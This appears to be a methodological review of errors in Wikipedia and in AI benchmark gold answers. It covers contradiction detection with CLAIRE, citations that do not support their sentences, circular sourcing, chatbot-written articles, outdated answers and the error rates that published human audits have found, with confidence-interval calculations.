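Semnani and colleagues at Stanford built a program called CLAIRE to find facts that another passage in Wikipedia contradicts. This takes more searching than ordinary fact-checking. In their example from the fact-checking benchmark FEVEROUS, one passage says that the Duke of Châtellerault received his title in 1515, but a table gives the wrong date. An ordinary fact-checking program can stop as soon as it finds the passage. CLAIRE keeps searching, so it may also find the table.

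The program starts with a short statement containing one piece of information. A language model searches Wikipedia for related passages and tables, reads up to 15 results per search, and uses them to decide what to look for next. It can take up to ten steps. It can also ask for an explanation of an unfamiliar term, or look up details that distinguish two people with the same name. It then scores how likely the statement is to be inconsistent, from 0 to 1, and a person makes the final decision.

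Semnani and colleagues applied CLAIRE to 700 facts drawn at random from a copy of the English Wikipedia dated 1 November 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and human reviewers confirmed 23, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). Across the whole encyclopedia, that interval would correspond to between 38 million and 122 million facts.

The same group used CLAIRE to build WikiCollide, a set of 955 facts that people labelled as consistent or inconsistent with the rest of Wikipedia. About 35% are inconsistent, but a filter had first selected facts that looked suspicious, so this percentage can't be applied to Wikipedia as a whole. The set is more useful for showing what the contradictions are about.

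| Type of contradiction | Share of 331 inconsistent facts |
|---|---|
| Numbers that differ by more than one unit | 31.7% |
| Numbers that differ by one unit | 23.0% |
| Logical conflict | 17.5% |
| Different definitions of a term | 10.6% |
| Dates, durations or order of events | 7.9% |
| Names of people, places or organisations | 6.0% |
| Categories or locations | 3.3% |

More than half of the contradictions involve numbers, which are also often used as gold answers because they are short and easy to grade. For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gives Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's article gives a birth date in February 1902, which would make him 34. A model that writes questions from the Niemeyer article alone would have no evidence of the contradiction.

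Other differences are harder to judge. One article converts the five-cent New York subway fare of 1904 to $2 in 2023 money, while another converts it to $1.70. The first figure may be rounded, so the annotators did not count the difference as a contradiction.

### Interpreting the 3.3%

The figure is a lower bound on contradictions because CLAIRE may have missed some among the 656 facts it did not flag. The confidence interval covers sampling error but not these misses. CLAIRE's accuracy and F1 score on the test half of WikiCollide imply that it caught about 86% of the inconsistent facts there and wrongly flagged about 42% of the consistent ones. If it also caught 86% in the random sample, the true rate would be roughly 3.8%. The rate could be higher still, because WikiCollide's annotators worked from CLAIRE's search results and may have missed the same contradictions.

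The 3.3% is also not an error rate, because it includes true facts that are contradicted elsewhere. For example, the statement that the duke received his title in 1515 is correct, but it counts as inconsistent because a table elsewhere is wrong. If one side of each contradiction were false and the sample were equally likely to include either side, about 1.6% of Wikipedia's facts would be both false and contradicted. The real share depends on how often articles repeat each version. If ten articles give the right date and one table gives the wrong one, ten of the eleven inconsistent facts are true.

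Errors that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts raise the share of false facts. The birth date of a little-known footballer may appear in only one article, and if it is wrong, no search of Wikipedia will reveal it. The share of false facts could therefore be below or above 3.3%. Benchmarks that favour obscure facts are probably more affected by these errors than the Wikipedia average would suggest.

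Semnani and colleagues also describe history as the subject with the highest "inconsistency rate", at 17.7%, and mathematics as having a markedly low one, at 5.6%. These figures can't be shares of all the facts in each subject. If they were, the overall rate of 3.3% would be their weighted average, and some subjects would have to be far below mathematics, which is presented as low.

The paper's appendix describes the same figures as a distribution of potentially inconsistent claims, which would mean that 17.7% of the flagged facts came from history articles. But 17.7% would be 7.8 of 44 facts or 4.1 of 23, so neither total fits exactly. Even if this reading is right, history may have the largest share only because more of the sample came from history articles, so the figure is not good evidence that a question about history is more likely to have a wrong gold answer.

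Contradictions in Wikipedia carry over into benchmarks. Semnani and colleagues converted AmbigQA's questions and answers into statements and found that 4.0% of the examples conflict with another part of Wikipedia, even though the answers are meant to be unique within it. The same was true of 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported in FEVEROUS. An annotator who had used a different article could have labelled those claims as refuted.

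The figure may be higher for FEVEROUS because its claims are longer. If each fact had a 3.3% chance of being contradicted, a claim combining two unrelated facts would have a 6.5% chance. As before, a contradiction means that the label depends on which article the annotator used, not necessarily that it is wrong.

### Contradictions that editors have marked

Wikipedia's editors can tag an article that contradicts itself or another article. Hou, Pascale and colleagues (2024) used these tags to build the *WikiContradict* benchmark. They collected about 1,200 tagged articles in February 2024, examined 261 tags and found 130 of them valid. Semnani and colleagues note that editors had since resolved many tagged cases, so a tag may remain after the problem has been fixed.

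Hou and colleagues then wrote 253 items, each with a question, two conflicting passages and two answers. In one item, the question is how many monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse, and the passages give different numbers, three and two. In 36% of the items, the reader has to infer the contradiction. For example, one passage gives the number of people who survived the sinking of the *Lusitania*, while the reader of the other has to subtract 1,195 deaths from 1,959 people on board.

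The tags could warn a benchmark builder to avoid a passage, but the people who prepare Wikipedia text for training language models usually remove them, so a builder who starts from a cleaned copy doesn't see the warnings. Also, only about 1,200 articles are tagged, while Semnani and colleagues estimate that there are tens of millions of contradicted facts.

Hou and colleagues tested five models from 2023 and 2024. When shown only one of two contradictory passages, the models gave that passage's answer in 83% to 98% of cases. When shown both, the best model correctly reported the conflict in only 10% of cases, or 44% when the prompt told it to watch for contradictions. Current models would probably recognise more conflicts, but a model that sees only one passage can't report a conflict, and many benchmark builders give the writing model a single passage.

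Weissman, Ayhan and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying Duplicate and Contradictory Information in Wikipedia*, looked for groups of nearly identical sentences in a July 2013 copy of Wikipedia. They classified 2,094 of these groups by hand and found contradictory facts in 5.8% of them. For example, one article put Bulgaria's population at the time of the Second Balkan War at 7 million, while an almost identical sentence in another put it at 4.5 million. The contradictions often arose because an editor had copied a sentence from one article to another and someone later updated only one of the copies.

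### Accuracy against outside evidence

In 2005, the journal *Nature* published the best-known test of Wikipedia against an outside authority, a comparison with *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. Experts looked for errors in articles from both and found about the same number in each, according to *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), an overview of research on Wikipedia. The comparison was informal, and the articles have had two decades of edits since. A count of errors per article also doesn't show what share of the facts are wrong.

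Benchmark builders who replace Wikipedia with a curated specialist database can't assume that its entries are correct. *Evaluating Language Models for Biomedical Fact-Checking* describes a manual review of 90 randomly selected entries from CIViC, a curated database of genetic variants in cancer. Seven of them (7.8%) needed revision. Because the sample was small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. The sample also included submissions that the database's editors had not yet accepted.

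Areia, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Research citations building trust in Wikipedia*, asked researchers whether a Wikipedia article accurately represented their own publication. The average agreement was 7.65 on a scale from 0 to 10. The respondents know their own publications well, but only 750 of the 21,854 people who received the survey completed it, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The survey ended in January 2023, so it predates most chatbot-written text.

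### Citations that do not support their sentences

In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) examined whether the sources cited in 1,485 Wikipedia biographies support the text. They split the text into small claims and had GPT-4o-mini judge each one against the cited sources. Of the claims in sentences that cited a publicly accessible source, 26.5% had no support in that source. Do and colleagues ran into the same problem when they built IRB from footnoted sentences.

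These claims may still be true, since some articles rely heavily on books or paywalled pages that may contain the evidence. The judgments are also uncertain. Human annotators agreed with each other only moderately, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with them about as well. The 26.5% is best read as the share of claims that a reader with an internet connection could not confirm from the cited pages.

Wikipedia editors usually put citations in an article's main text rather than its opening section, because the opening is meant to summarise the main text. But Walden and colleagues found that the main text did not support 19.3% of the claims in the openings. Dates and places of birth and death were common examples, since they often appeared nowhere else in the article. For 82% of the claims in the openings, the supporting sentences in the main text had no citations, so they could not be traced to an accessible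 source.

The opening summary of a Wikipedia article is a convenient source of facts for benchmarks. The Wiki Two-Hop method in FACTS Search, for example, starts with a question drawn from this summary. A birthplace is a natural subject for such a question, but the rest of the article may not support the stated birthplace.

Many Wikipedia sentences have no citation. Sáez Trumper (2026), in *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia*, says that articles often don't meet Wikipedia's policy that readers should be able to verify what they read. A benchmark builder can skip uncited sentences, as IRB does, but this leaves out many facts.

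A sentence may also be false even when its citation supports it. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, traced 1,181 citations of retracted scientific papers. Editors had added 71.6% of them either before the retraction or afterwards without a warning in the text. These citations stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years.

Retracted papers are a very small part of the roughly 1.6 million papers that Wikipedia cites. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected only if an editor removed it or added a visible warning to the article's text, so an automatic notice in the reference list was not enough. The delay in correcting these citations is still a problem for groundedness checks, because a program that compares an article with a retracted paper will find that the two agree unless it also checks whether the paper has been retracted.

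Some citations have nothing to do with their articles. For *Why is "Trypsin-sensitive photosynthetic activities in chloroplast membranes" cited*, Polygnotus (2026) searched Wikipedia for the first thousand papers in PubMed, a database of medical research, and found hundreds of articles that cite them for no apparent reason. A list of Chicago's tallest buildings, for example, cites the photosynthesis paper named in the title. Polygnotus blamed ChatGPT, but other editors found that at least two of the citations dated from 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Checkers would easily catch such citations by reading the cited papers, but not by only confirming that the papers exist.

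### Circular sourcing

*Online Disinformation and the Role of Wikipedia* (2019) describes how a false statement in Wikipedia can gain a citation that appears to support it. An outside publication repeats the statement, and an editor then cites that publication as evidence for it. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) notes that researchers had documented such cases by 2009.

An error in Wikipedia can last for years if a reliable source repeats it. In 2009 an editor entered 1991 as the release year of the Casio F-91W, a digital watch, and the BBC repeated that date in a 2011 article. Primary sources gave 1989, but other editors had trouble removing the wrong date because the BBC is normally reliable. They restored the correct one only after another news outlet reported on the mix-up in 2019.

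In 2015, a benchmark builder writing a question about the watch's release year would probably have taken the incorrect answer, 1991, from Wikipedia and found the same year reported by the BBC. The item would have passed both a groundedness check and a simple retrieval-based check, and a model that gave the correct year would have received no credit.

Known cases of circular sourcing don't show how common it is, because others may have gone undetected. Comparing the dates of sources with Wikipedia's edit history, which records when each statement first appeared, can help to find more. If a fact appears in no source older than the Wikipedia edit that added it, and later sources offer no evidence of their own, the builder should suspect that they copied it from Wikipedia.

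### Text written by chatbots

Some editors now add to these problems by pasting chatbot text into articles. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* refers to research from 2024 that found passages probably written by AI in more than 5% of new articles.

The fullest evidence on the accuracy of AI-written text in Wikipedia comes from Wiki Education, an organisation that trains students and others to edit Wikipedia and brings in about 19% of the English edition's new active editors. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (January 2026) describes a review of 3,078 articles that its participants had created since 2022. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 178 of them (about 6%), all created after the release of ChatGPT.

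Staff then spent a month comparing the flagged articles with their sources. Only 7% of the articles cited invented sources, the problem staff had expected to find. More often, a plausible sentence cited a real, relevant source that did not contain the information. More than two-thirds of the articles failed verification for this reason, and in most of the flagged articles nearly every cited sentence failed.

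The sentences may still be true, but their citations don't support them. IRB's support check would remove many of them because it reads each cited document, while a method that writes questions directly from the article would not.

Wiki Education's participants are mostly newcomers, so their articles may not be typical of Wikipedia. The organisation also began to warn participants and remove flagged text in 2025. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (mid-2026), the share of student work that Pangram flagged had fallen to just above 10%. Most of the flagged text was in drafts and exercises rather than published articles. The organisation has no good way to measure how much AI-written text Pangram misses.

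Wikipedia's editors have also tightened their rules on AI-generated text. In August 2025 they allowed quick deletion of obviously AI-generated articles, according to The Wikipedian's *The Top Ten Wikipedia Stories of 2025*. In March 2026 the English edition banned chatbot text from articles, except for assisted translation and minor copyediting. These rules should help, but editors still have to find the text.

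Benchmarks built from new Wikipedia articles are more exposed to errors introduced by chatbots than those built from older ones. Builders choose recent articles so that the tested models won't have seen them in training, but editors could have used chatbots to write them. A builder could compare each new article with its sources, or use only recent edits by experienced editors.

### Reasons to keep using Wikipedia

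Despite these faults, Wikipedia has an advantage over most other sources because anyone can see what an article cites, who changed it and when. Semnani, Walden, Shi and their colleagues could measure its faults only because this record is public. A commercial encyclopedia or private database might have just as many errors, but outsiders would have no way to count them.

Editors also correct mistakes, though not always quickly. Shi and colleagues found that editors tended to correct citations of retracted papers sooner when a bot had flagged the paper. Editors took longer when the paper had many academic citations, perhaps because they were reluctant to question it.

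Wikipedia is also useful for its breadth. It exists in more than 300 languages and covers a wide range of subjects in a common format, so one program can write benchmark items about all of them. The coverage is uneven, and *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* describes many topics as superficial. But a benchmark builder who used a separate authoritative source for each subject would need to learn the faults of each source.

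Wikipedia seems to be a reasonable source of benchmark questions but a weaker one for verifying their answers. Benchmark builders can find better evidence by having a person or program read the sources cited in its footnotes.

### Gold answers that go out of date

A gold answer that was right at first can go out of date. In July 2025, Jiang and colleagues looked for outdated answers in five benchmarks. TriviaQA, Natural Questions and BoolQ contain general questions, and BoolQ's questions have yes-or-no answers. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and SelfAware tests whether models recognise what they don't know.

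A language model picked out the time-sensitive questions, and a program searched the web for their current answers. For each of these questions, the researchers could compare the gold answer *y*, the current answer *y*\* and a model's reply *ŷ*. They defined three measures, all of which are calculated over the time-sensitive questions only:

- Dataset Drift Score = share of questions with *y* ≠ *y*\*
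- Evaluation Misleading Rate = share of questions with *ŷ* = *y*\* and *ŷ* ≠ *y*
- Temporal Alignment Gap = share with *ŷ* = *y*\* − share with *ŷ* = *y*

SelfAware, for example, still gives China as the most populous country, so this question adds to the drift score whatever a model replies. If the model replies "India", the question also adds to the misleading rate, because the benchmark marks a correct reply wrong. If the model replies "China", it gets credit for an outdated answer. The gap is how often a model agrees with the current answers minus how often it agrees with the gold answers, so a positive gap means the model is more up to date than the benchmark.

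The drift scores are high, but they apply only to time-sensitive questions, which are a minority in every benchmark. Multiplying a benchmark's drift score by its share of time-sensitive questions gives the proportion of the whole benchmark that is out of date.

| Benchmark | Year | Time-sensitive questions | Outdated share of these | Outdated share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
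| BoolQ | 2019 | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

TriviaQA is the oldest of the five datasets but has the smallest share of outdated answers, because few of its questions are about things that change.

Jiang and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024. The benchmarks marked up-to-date answers wrong on 7.6% to 24.1% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the model and benchmark. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate on four of the five benchmarks, and Qwen2.5-14B had a slightly higher rate on SelfAware. As a share of all questions, GPT-4o-mini's rate ranged from about 0.4% on TriviaQA to 4.5% on TruthfulQA.

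Some of these figures are probably too high, because they contradict each other. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini matched the current answer in 77.8% of cases, including 17.1% where it did not match the gold answer. In the other 60.7%, it matched both, so the two answers should also match each other. At most 39.3% of the gold answers would then be out of date, not the reported 63.8%.

Natural Questions has a similar problem. GPT-4o-mini's misleading rate there is 24.1%, and the drift score is 24.2%. Taken literally, these figures mean that the model gave the current answer to almost every outdated question, yet its answers matched the current ones only 37% of the time overall. A likely explanation is that a language model judged each pair of answers separately and did not always apply the same standard for a match.

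Errors in the earlier steps add to the uncertainty. Some search results were inaccurate, and human labels for a sample of questions imply that about one in six questions selected as time-sensitive was not. The study shows convincingly that outdated answers exist and cause models to lose credit, but its percentages are rough.

Outdated source text can also mislead a model that has learned the newer facts. Jiang and colleagues tested the models on BoolQ questions with and without the passage that comes with each question. GPT-4o-mini's gap was +4.4 percentage points without the passage and −14.9 with it, so the passage shifted its replies toward the old answers. A model that writes benchmark items from an old article will probably follow the article in the same way.

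### Preventing and finding outdated items

The simplest remedy for outdated facts is to put a date in the question, such as the census year in a question about a city's population. This works only if the source gives a date, and many Wikipedia sentences do not. Dated questions also can't test whether a model's information is current. Other benchmarks, including FACTS Search, avoid facts that are likely to change.

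A builder can instead keep a frozen copy of the source, as Semnani and colleagues did. Anyone can then see what the articles said when the items were written, and repeat the checks. A frozen copy suits a test of what a model learned in training, if the training text comes from about the same time. But it preserves errors that Wikipedia's editors may have corrected since. Comparing the copy with the current articles would reveal many of these corrections, along with facts that have changed. A person could then review only the items whose supporting sentence is different.

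Benchmarks such as RealTimeQA and FreshQA use regular updates to keep their answers current, while HalluLens and IRB can generate new items from newer articles. An updated answer can still be outdated if its source is. When the same sentence appears in two articles and an editor has updated only one, the answer depends on which article the program reads. Jiang and colleagues found current answers in Wikipedia for only 22.3% of their questions and had to search elsewhere for the rest. Newer articles are also more likely to contain chatbot text, and editors have had less time to correct them.

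Comparing an item with other articles can reveal both outdated facts and ordinary contradictions. In the random sample, discarding every fact that CLAIRE flagged would have removed the 23 confirmed contradictions and 21 other facts, together 6.3% of the sample. That is a small loss for a builder who can generate each replacement for about a cent, as IRB does, although the search also costs money.

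When an item is worth keeping, a person can consult the original source to decide which article is right. In a test, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE than with their usual tools. CLAIRE can't help with a fact that appears in only one article, or with a mistake that every article repeats. To check these, a builder needs a source that didn't get its information from Wikipedia, like the ones that gave the watch's release year as 1989.

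## Human audits and the error rates they have found

Automatic checks remove some wrong items, but people have to examine the items to find out how many remain. Few benchmark builders can afford to have people review thousands of items, so most have a sample reviewed and estimate the error rate from it. The published rates range from under 1% to more than half. Much of this variation comes from differences between the audits, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the audit was done.

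### How an audit works

An auditor first draws a random sample of items. If a benchmark has distinct parts, the auditor may sample each part separately, so that a small part with many faults isn't overlooked. Ideally, the auditor finalizes the sample before the review begins and hides from reviewers how models answered. A reviewer who knows that every model missed a question may look harder for a fault in it.

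The reviewers then judge each item against written criteria, usually with at least two people working independently. If they disagree, they can discuss the item until they agree, let a third person decide, or count the item as faulty if either of them objects. This choice can change the error rate considerably. If two reviewers each object to 5% of the items, but only 2% of the items draw objections from both, the error rate is 8% when one objection is enough and 2% when both must object.

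*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, October 2026) describes its audit in unusual detail. The benchmark tests whether misleading passages can cause a model to get a question wrong that it would otherwise answer correctly. Each multiple-choice question comes with three short passages. For example, one candidate question asks for Nebraska's minimum wage on 1 January 1997. One passage gives the correct figure, $4.25. Another correctly gives $5.15 as the 1998 figure, and the third falsely gives $5.15 as the 1997 figure.

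Before the audit, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 screened all 1,100 candidates and flagged 266. A human reviewer found no confirmed problem in 155 of these, excluded 64 and set aside the other 47 for revision or further checks. The release also left out those 47 and has 959 main items and a supplement of 25.

The models flagged none of the 400 candidates generated from a database of economic statistics with fixed templates, but 168 of the 400 from SituatedQA, a set of questions whose answers depend on time or place. Opus flagged about twice as many candidates as Astra overall. Astra had helped to word the passages, which might have made it more lenient, but in the supplement it flagged more candidates than Opus.

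Wang and colleagues drew 150 of the main items for the audit, with a fixed number from each part. Two people reviewed each item, drawn from six members of the research group who had not helped to write the items. They answered three yes-or-no questions about whether the passages supported the intended answers for the intended date, place or subject. Both reviewers approved 149 of the 150 items. The other item's question named a Jamie Elliott, but its passages named a James Harry Elliott, and it was unclear whether they were the same person. A third reviewer confirmed the fault.

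This audit tested how well the items followed their design. The reviewers were told to assume the source facts were correct and not to look anything up, so if the database had the wrong minimum wage for Nebraska, the item would still have passed. The audit also left out the supplement, which had lost 75 of its 100 candidates.

### The FACTS Search rule

In FACTS Search, Cheng and colleagues require all three raters to find an answer correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years, which is one of the strictest published rules. The last judgment is partly a guess, since raters can't know, for example, when a sporting record will be broken.

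Strictly speaking, this is a filter rather than an audit, because it checks every item and removes the faulty ones instead of estimating how many there are. Requiring all three raters to agree lets through far fewer wrong answers than a majority vote would. If each rater independently missed 20% of wrong answers, a majority vote would let 10.4% through, compared with the 0.8% calculated earlier for the unanimous rule.

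The unanimous rule also discards more sound questions than a majority vote would. If each rater mistakenly objected to 5% of sound questions, the unanimous rule would discard 14% of them and a majority vote less than 1%. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many questions the raters rejected or any audit of the questions that remained, so the final benchmark's error rate is unknown.

### Audits of finished questions

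Li and colleagues hired crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk to audit AutoBencher's questions. For each question, GPT-4 Turbo first picked out the paragraph of the Wikipedia article that seemed to contain the answer. The workers then judged whether the gold answer was correct according to that paragraph. If the paragraph didn't contain the answer, another round of workers received the whole article. Li and colleagues doubted that crowd workers could check the mathematics questions, so they had PhD students in computer science do it.

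The overall error rate was 5%. It was about 3% for mathematics and economics, 6.7% for history and 7.2% for science, although a table in the paper's appendix gives the history and science figures the other way round. The paper doesn't say how many items the workers reviewed.

For everything except mathematics, the workers judged agreement with Wikipedia. They would probably have approved the question about the major advantage of Fordism, because the article supports the gold answer, even though other answers also fit. Li and colleagues note that their 5% error rate is similar to the label error rates of 1% to 5% that earlier research found in human-written benchmarks.

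Do and colleagues used a broader definition of a fault when they audited IRB. Student volunteers reviewed 200 random items, two to each item, and discussed any disagreements. They judged whether the question was clear, whether answering it required all the facts behind it, and whether the answer was correct and unique. They passed 189 items, while ten had malformed questions and one had more than one correct answer.

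The reviewers judged these points in order and stopped if a question was malformed. They therefore checked only 190 answers, and found one fault (0.5%). Some of the ten malformed questions may also have had wrong answers. The reviewers were told to judge whether the facts taken from Wikipedia justified the answer, so this audit could not detect errors in Wikipedia either.

No item failed the test of whether all its facts were needed, but reviewers were instructed to tick any fact that contained useful information. According to the paper, answering a question must require every fact. Under the instructions, a question with one essential fact and one mildly helpful one would pass.

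For comparison, OpenAI estimated an error rate of about 3% for SimpleQA, whose questions were written by people. To check the benchmark, another person answered a random sample of 1,000 questions, and 5.6% of these answers did not match the gold answer. OpenAI's researchers examined the mismatches and found that half came from mistakes by that person or the automatic grader. The other half, 2.8% of the sample, reflected real problems such as an ambiguous question or websites that disagreed.

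### Drafts and unchecked items

*DisastQA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much editing a generated benchmark may need before an audit finds a low error rate. The benchmark has 3,000 questions about disasters such as floods and earthquakes. A language model drafted them from reports and other documents, and disaster researchers edited the drafts.

| Part of the draft | Share rewritten |
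|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 35% |
| Wrong options for those questions | 45% |
| Open-ended questions | 30% |
| Answers to open-ended questions | 80–100% |

Chen and colleagues estimate that 15% to 20% of the draft questions contained factual errors and another 10% to 15% had ambiguous wording. In about a quarter of the multiple-choice drafts, the wrong options were too easy to rule out. The share of drafts rewritten is not an error rate, because the researchers also rewrote drafts to improve their style. For example, one draft read "What things that people do cause acid rain to happen?", and the revision only made the wording more formal.

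After the editing, experts from the project answered 1,000 of the multiple-choice questions and matched the gold answer on 954. The 4.6% mismatch rate is comparable to the 5.6% in OpenAI's test, and both may include mistakes by the people answering. The rate may also miss some wrong gold answers, because an expert who guesses among four options has a one in four chance of matching the gold answer even when it is wrong.

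*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) compares Icelandic benchmarks made with and without human checks. Three of the authors, all trained in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, rated sampled items as valid, flawed or severely flawed.

The most useful comparison is between IcelandicQA and MultiWikiQA-IS, two sets of questions and answers that language models wrote from Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote IcelandicQA, and people then checked and corrected it. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote MultiWikiQA-IS, which nobody corrected. Fewer than half of the 250 items sampled from MultiWikiQA-IS were valid. In a sample of 200 items from IcelandicQA, a much larger share were valid, although some had errors.

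One MultiWikiQA-IS question asks which married couple had a son called Sigurjón Nordal. It comes with an article about the philosopher Salvör Nordal that never mentions Sigurjón, and the gold answer is Salvör's parents.

Human correction probably accounts for much of the difference, but different models also wrote the two sets. The ratings don't separate false answers from bad Icelandic, so the share of false answers in MultiWikiQA-IS may be much lower than the share of flawed items. Ingimundarson and colleagues acknowledge that the raters knew which benchmarks were machine-made, which may have influenced their ratings.

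MultiWikiQA's own quality check had missed these problems. Crowd workers rated the fluency of 150 Icelandic items at about 2.7 out of 3, but they were told to ignore whether a question could be answered, so the question about Sigurjón could still score well.

Some benchmarks produced by people also contained errors. According to the Belebele paper, fluent speakers translated this reading test without machine translation, but in the Icelandic version, one answer marked correct uses the word for the bird instead of the country Turkey.

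Dutta, Patil and Bajaj report another high error rate in *Knowledge After Collapse* (November 2026). They study what models do after a user talks them into a false answer. Each item combines a question from an existing set, such as TriviaQA, with two paraphrases and three wrong answers of varying difficulty. Language models wrote and verified these additions.

Two authors independently reviewed all 690 items used in the main experiments, judging each on 12 points without seeing how any model had answered. After settling their disagreements, they accepted 462 items, and later checks reduced this to 457. About 34% of the items therefore failed, even though models had already verified the generated parts.

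The more parts an item has, the more likely it is to contain a fault. If each of the five additions had an independent 8% chance of a fault, about 34% of items would contain at least one. So the rate is compatible with each part being generated fairly reliably, and it doesn't mean that a third of the gold answers are wrong.

### Comparing the published rates

| Benchmark | Faulty | Sample | Reviewers | What counted as a fault |
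|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBencher, by Li and colleagues | 5% | Size not reported | Crowd workers, or PhD students for mathematics | The answer is wrong, judged against Wikipedia except in mathematics |
| IRB, by Do and colleagues | 5.5% | 200 | Two students per item | A malformed question, an unneeded fact, or an answer that is wrong or not unique |
| MisleadQA, by Wang and colleagues | 0.7% | 150 | Two members of the research group per item | A passage does not follow the design |
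| DisastQA, by Chen and colleagues | 4.6% | 1,000 | Experts from the project | An expert's answer differs from the gold answer |
| SimpleQA, by OpenAI | About 3% | 1,000 | One person's answers, then an inspection of mismatches | An ambiguous question or conflicting sources |
| MultiWikiQA-IS, audited by Ingimundarson and colleagues | More than half | 250 | Three linguists | Any error of fact or language |
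| *Knowledge After Collapse*, by Dutta and colleagues | 34% | 690 | Two of the authors | Failure on an audit of 12 points |

The rates in the second column are not a sound basis for ranking the benchmarks, because they depend on which faults are counted and who counts them. The IRB audit gives 5.5% if every fault counts and 0.5% if only faults in the answers count. For SimpleQA, Haas and colleagues dropped about 12% of the questions in a harder subset, four times OpenAI's estimated error rate for the whole benchmark.

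The audits also took place at different stages. Error rates should be higher for drafts than for finished items, because later checks remove many of the faults. In DisastQA, 15% to 20% of drafts had factual errors, but only 4.6% of the finished multiple-choice items produced a mismatch. Figures such as the 13% to 14% of items that human reviewers removed from Chinese SimpleQA, or ReFACT's pass rates of 57% to 58%, show how many items the builders discarded. They reflect the quality of the generating model and the earlier checks, and the published benchmark may be much cleaner.

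The audits also differ in whether reviewers looked beyond the source. Reviewers checked IRB, MisleadQA and AutoBencher's history, science and economics questions only against the source, so the resulting error rates exclude errors in the source itself. Including those errors might raise the rates substantially, judging by the contradictions that Semnani and colleagues found in AmbigQA and FEVEROUS. OpenAI's 3% estimate for SimpleQA includes questions on which websites disagreed, a kind of fault that IRB's 5.5% excludes.

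### The uncertainty from a small sample

Even with identical criteria, small samples can make two benchmarks look different by chance. A 95% interval shows which true rates are compatible with a sample. One common version, the Wilson interval, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the share of faulty items in the sample, *n* is the number of items and *z* is 1.96. The IRB audit found 11 faulty items in 200, so *p* is 5.5% and the interval runs from about 3.1% to 9.6%. If that range holds for all 1,838 questions the program generated, roughly 57 to 176 of them are faulty.

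The interval extends further above 5.5% than below it. A simpler textbook formula gives a symmetrical interval of 2.3% to 8.7%, but it becomes unreliable when a sample contains few faults. For MisleadQA, which had one fault in 150 items, that formula would put the lower limit below zero, whereas the Wilson interval is 0.1% to 3.7%. The Wilson interval treats the audit as a simple random sample, which is only approximately right because the parts of MisleadQA were not sampled in proportion to their size.

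For SimpleQA, 28 faults in 1,000 items give an interval of 1.9% to 4.0%. This overlaps the interval for IRB, and the difference between the two samples could have arisen by chance. The audits therefore don't show that the generated questions are worse than the human-written ones, even if we ignore the audits' different criteria.

AutoBencher's 5% error rate is reported without a sample size, so its precision is unknown. If the rate came from 100 items, the confidence interval would be about 2% to 11%. With 1,000 items, it would be about 4% to 6.5%. The differences between subjects are even less certain, because each subject's rate comes from only part of the sample.

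Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many items, so an auditor would need roughly 800 items to halve the width of IRB's interval. A larger sample would not correct for criteria that miss a type of fault, or for reviewers who don't notice it.

### How accurate the reviewers are

When reviewers find very few faults, their agreement with each other is almost no evidence of whether they would notice one, though auditors often cite it as a sign of reliability. In the MisleadQA audit, both reviewers gave the same verdict on 149 of 150 items, or 99.3%. But the reviewers approved an item in 299 of 300 judgments, and two people who approved items at random at that rate would also agree about 99.3% of the time.

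A better test is to hide items with known errors among the ones under review. In March 2026, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues did this in *DeepFact* with claims from long AI-written research reports. They recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as public health and control theory. Each specialist proposed research questions in areas where they had published, then chose from the resulting reports the three they felt most confident checking.

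A quarter of the claims the specialists received were hidden tests. Four out of five test claims contained a planted error, such as a reversed cause and effect or a finding generalized beyond the group studied. The other test claims were narrow ones that a cited source supported. The specialists knew about the hidden tests and knew that their full payment depended on passing them.

Working without help, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. If the scored claims had the same four-to-one ratio of faulty to supported claims, the specialists caught between 51% of the planted errors (if they got every supported claim right) and 76% (if they got every supported claim wrong). Rejecting every claim would have scored about 80%, if any rejection of a faulty claim counted as correct, so their main weakness was probably accepting too many faulty claims.

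The specialists' score is more relevant to benchmarks in science or medicine, where a reviewer may have to weigh conflicting studies, and can't be applied directly to short questions about dates and names. Checking one claim in a research report can take hours and may require reading several papers. On SimpleQA's short questions, a single person matched 94.4% of the gold answers in OpenAI's test.

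An audit's result can be corrected if the reviewers' accuracy is known. As in the formula for automatic checks, *b* and *s* are the shares of faulty and sound items that pass. If *r* is now the true share of faulty items in the sample, the share that the reviewers report as faulty, *o*, is

*o* = *r*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*)

which gives

*r* = (*o* − (1 − *s*)) / (*s* − *b*)

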